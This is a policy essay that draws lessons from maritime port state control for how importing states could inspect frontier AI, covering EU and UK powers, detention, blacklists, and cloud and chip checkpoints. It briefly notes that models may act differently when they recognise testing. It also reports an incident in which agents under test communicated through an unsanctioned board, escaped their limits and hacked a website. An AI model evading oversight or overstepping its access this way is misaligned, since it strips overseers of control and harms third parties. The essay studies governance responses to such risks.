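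One would hope for roughly this result from a system that detains ships only for clear hazards. Uneven reporting might explain part of the difference, since owners may not report a minor fire, while a sinking is hard to miss. Even so, the result does not support the idea that inspections prevent all kinds of accidents.

Other claims rest on weaker evidence. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, say inspections played a major role in the worldwide fall in accidents, though they can't prevent every hazard. But their data, from 42,000 inspections in the Indian Ocean region, cover deficiencies rather than accidents. The Asia-Pacific group, the Tokyo MoU, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, it regards the falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation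 with the detention rate, as proof of success. Ships and navigation equipment also improved over those years, so we can't tell from the correlation how much inspections contributed.

Detention rates are an even poorer measure, because they can rise for good or bad reasons. Ships may have got worse, or inspectors may have got better at choosing which ones to board. These are the Paris MoU's figures for selected years:

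| Year | Inspections | Detentions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17,849 | 691 | 3.87% |
| 2019 | 17,918 | 536 | 2.99% |
| 2020 | 13,169 | 387 | 2.94% |
| 2022 | 17,307 | 739 | 4.27% |
| 2025 | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% |

The group's leaders say that recent rates are significantly higher than before the pandemic and may indicate falling standards. The current rate is significantly higher than in 2019, but only slightly higher than in 2016. The starting year also matters for a study by Survitec, a maritime safety company, which found that detentions worldwide had risen by about 70% in five years, according to The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*. The Paris MoU's detentions rose by 78% from 2020 to 2025, but 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, and the 2025 total was slightly below that of 2016.

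The safest conclusion is that inspections get many defects repaired and prevent some of the worst accidents. Nobody has measured precisely how many.

### Strict and lenient inspectors

A ship's chance of detention depends partly on where it docks. *On ship Detentions* (2023) analysed monthly data from 2010 to 2021 and found that the region of the port helped explain detentions, alongside the ship's flag and the type of deficiency. Spain and Italy were the strictest in the Paris region, and China and Japan in the Tokyo region. Some of this variation may reflect differences between the ships that call there, which are hard to rule out.

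The same flag can also do much better in one region than in another. Sierra Leone is on the grey list in Paris, with a detention rate of 5.8%. In Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* it is on the lowest of the three lists, with 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections, or 13.6%. Comoros has the opposite pattern, with 23.2% in Paris and 14.5% in Tokyo. The flags probably have different ships in each region, since neither region detains more ships from both flags.

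The Paris MoU runs seminars and training courses to make its inspectors more consistent. The European Parliament and Council's *Amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) goes further by requiring at least two inspectors for an expanded inspection wherever possible. A second inspector should make it harder for one person's leniency or mood to decide the result. EU member states must put the directive into national law by July 2027.

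### Ships that avoid inspectors

An owner could also plan around the inspections that countries are allowed to miss. EU members may miss up to 10% of compulsory inspections, and a country with more high-priority ships than its quota may miss up to 40%. If a ship calls only at night, or too briefly for a proper inspection, the country doesn't have to count the inspection as missed. These allowances spare small authorities impossible workloads. Under the new directive, countries are to give priority to ships that rarely visit the EU, and to make sure that regular night-time callers don't escape inspection altogether.

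A ban applies only in the region that imposed it, so a ship banned in Europe can still look for cargo elsewhere. Inspectors there may be just as strict, but there may be fewer of them, or the ships they inspect may be worse. In the Black Sea region, detentions in 2025 equalled 9.07% of the ships inspected, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. This high figure is consistent with bad ships gathering where they can still trade, but it could also reflect an older local fleet.

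Little is known about how many owners avoid strict ports, because inspection records include only the ships that arrive. The same gap affects the Swedish results, because if strict inspections drive the worst ships away, the ships that still arrive will look better even though the worst ones are still at sea.

Ships that never call at a member's port escape port state control. The Paris MoU warns in its annual report that substandard ships are passing through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Many of the tankers that carry sanctioned oil operate this way. A wreck would still pollute the members' beaches.

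These ships can barely appear in the statistics. Gabon's register has grown rapidly, but Paris MoU inspectors carried out only two inspections of ships under its flag in 2025, and neither led to a detention. A flag needs 30 inspections over three years to be placed on the white, grey or black list, so Gabon is on none of them.

### The conditions that made it work

Port state control has worked best where all of the following conditions were met. Most of its failures come from one of them being missing.

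1. Governments had already agreed on standards. Inspectors in Rotterdam and Lisbon enforce the same conventions, and an owner can't easily dismiss those rules as one country's protectionism.
2. The ship had to come to the port to earn its money. This gives the port power over an owner it may never be able to find or sue, and it is the condition that sanctioned tankers escape.
3. A trained person could find the danger by looking. Inspectors need years of experience at sea or in engineering, but they can test a fire pump in minutes. They have more trouble with forged certificates and records of work done elsewhere.
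4. The port could act at once. It can hold a ship without first winning in court, and an appeal doesn't release it. If the owner claims compensation for an unjustified delay, the owner has to prove it.
5. Neighbouring ports acted together. Quotas keep members from leaving the work to others, and shared bans stop a ship from simply moving along the coast. A country that wants to join must have ratified the relevant conventions and have enough qualified inspectors.
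6. Records followed the ship. Each one keeps the same identification number for life, so inspectors in Spain can see what their colleagues in Norway found under an earlier name and flag.
7. Penalties reached the flag state as well as the owner. Because a flag's record affects every ship on its register, the registry has a reason to expel the worst ones.
8. The port state would suffer from an accident itself. France didn't need an international body to persuade it to care about tankers off Brittany, and it had voters who would remember the oil.

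## How importing states could inspect frontier AI

Countries that import AI have much the same reason to inspect it as France had to inspect tankers, because a foreign model could enable a cyberattack or an epidemic that hurts their own people. But inspecting models is harder than inspecting ships, since governments have not agreed on standards for frontier models as they have for lifeboats, and a model can serve customers in a country while running abroad.

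### What could serve as the port

A port has power over shipowners because they have to unload there to get paid. The nearest equivalent for AI is the point where a developer reaches its customers. According to Leicht, countries now import AI through three main channels: downloadable models, consumer subscriptions and application programming interfaces (APIs). A business using an API sends questions to a developer's model and pays for the answers. A government can regulate these businesses more easily than it can regulate consumers, and a downloadable model may involve no sale.

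| Possible port | What a government could do there | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access for businesses | Forbid them to buy a model that has not passed inspection | Purchases through a foreign subsidiary |
| App stores and subscriptions | Order stores to remove an app and banks to stop payments | Websites that accept foreign payment |
| Cloud hosting | Forbid local data centres to run the model | Models that run abroad |
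| Public procurement | Refuse to buy without test results and a right to audit | Developers that don't need the government's business |
| Chip supply | Make inspection a condition of export | Hosts that already have chips or can smuggle them |

Public procurement is the easiest place to start, because a government can require inspection in a contract without claiming authority over foreign companies. Leicht recommends national framework agreements in which developers guarantee a country's government and businesses access to their models on set terms. He wants these agreements mainly to secure supply, but Britain could also use one to get its inspectors early access to each new model. A small country would have less to offer in return.

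### What an inspector would examine

Inspectors would first test what the model can do, for example by asking it to break into a practice computer network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already runs such tests. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

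If a model completes a dangerous task in an inspector's test, that is clear evidence of a dangerous ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the same model might succeed with better instructions or more time. Unlike equipment such as a fire pump, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Inspectors would also need to examine the developer to learn who can copy the model's weights, what went wrong during training and how staff use the model internally. That information is in company records and data centres, often in another country.

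Inspectors could identify a model by a short code calculated from its weights, much as a ship is identified by a number it keeps for life. Any change to the weights would change the code, so a data centre in Britain could confirm that it was running the version that passed inspection. Nobody in Britain could make that check if Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, ran the model abroad and sent only the answers to Britain. Larkspur could also change the model's filters without touching the weights, so inspectors would have to examine the whole service and repeat the inspection after major changes.

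### What detention would mean

Detaining a model would mean stopping its sale or use until the developer fixed the problem. This would hurt the importing country much more than detaining a ship hurts a port. When Rotterdam holds a bulk carrier, the owner loses perhaps $20,000 a day, but the city is barely affected. If Britain suspended a model that its hospitals used to read scans, patients would face longer waits that same day. Officials would therefore hesitate to suspend the model, and the developer would expect them to hesitate.

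Inspection before release avoids most of this problem, because nobody depends on the model yet. After release, a government could let customers go back to the previous version while the developer repaired the new one. The developer would have to keep the old version running, which the government could require as a condition of sale.

### The EU's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission most of the powers it would need to inspect a foreign developer. Article 54 requires a company from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union before selling a general-purpose model there, so that officials have someone to deal with. The article exempts openly licensed models unless they are among the most advanced.

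Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses information, access or a measure under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

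These powers are weaker than a port's in two ways. A port can physically hold a ship, whereas a developer that kept selling in defiance of the Commission would at first risk only a fine. The Act also doesn't require an official inspection before release. A developer assesses its own model, and the Commission might not examine it until people are already using it.

### Britain's cyber security bill

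Britain has inspectors but lacks the legal powers to back them up. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's rules for AI safety. The government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt their deployment. AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, so there is no guarantee that it will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the developer's.

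The government has been trying to fill some of these gaps by amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would regulate data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and designated "critical suppliers", according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

Amendments from August 2026 come closest to a power of detention. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior minister could, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier. The minister could also make them restrict, disable or remove products they already had. The order would bind the British customer, so it would work even if the supplier had no office in Britain and refused to cooperate.

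The minister would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy of the order. Secrecy may help when the threat is a hostile state, but it would make the power less effective as a safety measure. European port inspectors publish the names of detained ships, which puts pressure on owners and warns other ports. A developer that never learned of an order could not fix the fault, and other countries would keep buying the model.

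*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. On 19 October the government tabled a clause about AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

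Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer in any country could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company used its model, or a product built on a downloadable model it had released. She objects that Parliament had only about a day to examine these powers.

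Both accounts could be right if the clause grants wide powers for a narrow purpose. The regulations would then determine whether Britain got a general inspection regime or a way to investigate accidents. Even on Smith's reading, the power depends on a link to essential services, so it might not cover a model used only by consumers and small firms.

Other members of Parliament wanted to go further. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would give the government "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. A clause from Lord Clement-Jones, mentioned in the UK Parliament's list of proposed Lords amendments, would give AISI powers over standards, inspection and enforcement. Shutting down a British data centre could stop a downloaded model running there, but it would not stop a model running in another country.

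Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The article, published four days later, still described the bill as proposed legislation.

### Reynolds's objection

Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, opposes making independent testing before release a legal duty. He told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that it would be a problem if Britain did so and "lost access to the frontier models". He said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies but no rules. Constantin adds that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator.

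Developers now show AISI models that they have no duty to show it. If AISI could also ban those models, developers might disclose only what the law required. Lord Clement-Jones's proposal would increase that risk by having the same body examine models and ban them. Britain could reduce the risk by keeping AISI as an adviser and giving another body the power to stop a model, although developers would presumably expect the two to share information.

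Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee accepts that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. But the EU regulates the same companies by attaching obligations to sales, and Britain could do the same as long as developers want British customers. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has also called for pre-release testing to become the norm. Narayan, a minister in Reynolds's own government, told Parliament in October that it could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products.

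The best available evidence on lost access comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Smith cites its finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, and other differences between the two markets could explain some of that gap. However, the Commission couldn't enforce its rules on frontier developers until August 2026, so these figures may be a poor guide to what companies would do under a law with enforceable penalties.

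The weight of Reynolds's objection depends on whether all developers would leave or only one. Suppose a testing law would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster costing Britain £1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit worth £1 billion a year. The business committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. If losing the frontier models meant losing all of that, the law would be worth passing only if the chance of losing them were below about 2.6%. If only one developer left and its rivals took over most of its customers, Britain might lose a tenth as much, and the law would be worth passing if the chance of that departure were below about 26%.

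The £38 billion overstates the loss, since Britain would keep its older models. The £1 billion is invented, and it may be too high for a law that only Britain passed. If a developer skipped the British market and sold an untested model everywhere else, Britain would lose the service and still face most of the danger. This is the best argument for Reynolds's view that one country can't act alone, and it also supports passing the law jointly with others. The committee is already taking evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

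### Too few models for a blacklist

Countries that inspected models together could not grade developers the way ports grade ships' flags, because that method requires too many inspections. Under the Paris MoU's formula, a flag with no detentions still needs 50 inspections to reach the white list. At 49, the limit on detentions is just below zero, so even a perfect record can't meet it.

CSIS estimates that only about 18 models were near or above California's threshold in May 2026. Even if inspectors had examined all 18 and found nothing wrong, the entire industry's record would have been too short for the white list and below the minimum of 30 inspections for any listing. A developer that released four models a year would need more than twelve years to reach 50 inspections, and its earliest models would be a poor guide to its latest.

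Lowering the 30-inspection minimum would not solve the problem, because short records are misleading. If each of a developer's models has a 10% chance of a serious fault that inspectors would find, the developer has a 28% chance of passing 12 inspections in a row, but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50. Very bad developers would stand out sooner, since without the minimum, three failures in 12 inspections would be enough for the black list.

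#### Audits of each developer

Ports need statistics partly because they must choose which of thousands of ships to board. With a few dozen frontier AI models to cover, inspectors can examine every one and spend months with each developer.

They can also find large samples inside a single company. For example, an auditor might check 500 randomly chosen log-ins to the computers that hold a model's weights. If all 500 were authorised, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all log-ins were unauthorised. This would show whether the company usually followed its own procedures, but it wouldn't prove that the weights were safe, because one unauthorised log-in might be enough to steal the model.

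#### Shared evaluations and recognition

If ten countries each evaluated 18 models at $2 million a model, they would spend $360 million. Dividing the models among themselves and recognising each other's results would cut the total to $36 million, and each developer would face one set of tests instead of ten. The countries would first have to agree on the tests, which the financial regulators in GFIN's cross-border trials had not done.

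Recognition also spreads an inspector's mistakes to every country that relies on it. If all ten countries rely on one inspector that has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, there is a 20% chance that all ten will admit a model with that ability. A second, independent inspection would cut this to 4% and cost the group another $36 million. The second team would need different methods, because two teams running the same test would tend to miss the same things.

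A government that hopes to attract a developer might pass that developer's models too easily. Other countries could refuse to count inspections by the host country, but that would exclude the United States, which has the best access to most developers.

A host like the desert country might train only one or two models, which would give importing countries very few results to judge it by. They could audit its regulator instead, as they would under the proposal to certify countries.

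### Harm that never reaches the port

A model can do damage before anyone offers it for sale. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from the chair of the science committee, describes an incident from July 2026. Several OpenAI agents still being tested communicated through an unsanctioned message board, escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. An importing country that inspected only products on sale could not have inspected these agents before the attack.

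Internal use creates the same gap and may be growing. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) published the prime minister's evidence to MPs on 30 November. Burnham quoted a letter in which AISI told him that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, though AISI considered it highly uncertain how far this would go. The business committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use among its ten gaps, but a British law on these would bind few of the leading developers unless Britain made compliance a condition of selling there.

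Governments also can't fully control downloadable models, because they can ban their use but can't recall the copies. A law-abiding company would obey a ban, but a criminal with a copy on rented hardware would not need to buy anything from the developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is particularly concerned about Chinese models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

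Customers can also reach a model through a third country. A British accountancy firm might buy software from an Irish company that sends the firm's questions to Larkspur's model in the desert. Britain could require the firm to find out which model its supplier uses. It would be much harder to stop a person who disguised their location and subscribed from home. And a ban on sales in Britain would not stop someone in another country from using the model to attack British computers.

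### Cloud and chip suppliers as checkpoints

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests regulating frontier AI partly through the companies that supply its computing power. It compares them to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding. A cloud company could protect AI models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers tell regulators, and cut off any that broke the rules.

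A cloud company can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and it can estimate the amount of computation without reading any code. Suppose Larkspur rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold. A regulator that received this figure would know that Larkspur was training a frontier model even if it had announced nothing.

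But if Larkspur could divide the work equally among four cloud companies, each would count less than 0.8 × 10^26 and none would see a run above the threshold. Unless they pooled their records, they would be in the same position as the supervisors who each saw only part of BCCI. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that a cloud company can't tell what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. They hope new techniques will let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets.

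Importing states have some influence over cloud companies. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and some of them sell cloud services in Europe. The EU could require those that do to report large training runs anywhere in the world as a condition of doing business there. The US government might well object, and a company that both owns data centres and trains models would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies' use of their own data centres, and warn that AI work will move to laxer countries unless many governments adopt the rules. National rules can also be easily reversed. Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 American order under which cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

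Chip suppliers could help most with overseeing training in a country that has promised not to regulate. An exporting government could license chips for the desert country only if the data centre there reported large training runs and admitted inspectors. The country would have a reason to keep to these terms because it would need newer chips within a few years. But few importing states control any part of the chip supply, and the United States currently uses its control for other purposes. Its November 2026 rule, for example, favours companies for being headquartered in the United States, not for training safely.

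| Gap | What cloud companies could do | What chip suppliers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a country without rules | Report the run, or refuse the customer | Require inspection before delivery |
| Internal use | Report how much computation a developer uses, but rarely what for | Require continued inspection in return for newer chips |
| Downloadable models | Refuse to run a known dangerous model, if they can recognise it | Very little, since a copy needs few chips |
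| Access through a third country | Check who their customers are | Very little |

Inspectors would have to examine a downloadable model before its developer published the weights. Importing states could demand this of a developer that wanted to sell to them. If the developer sold them nothing, these states would need help from its home government, which for most leading developers is the US or Chinese government.
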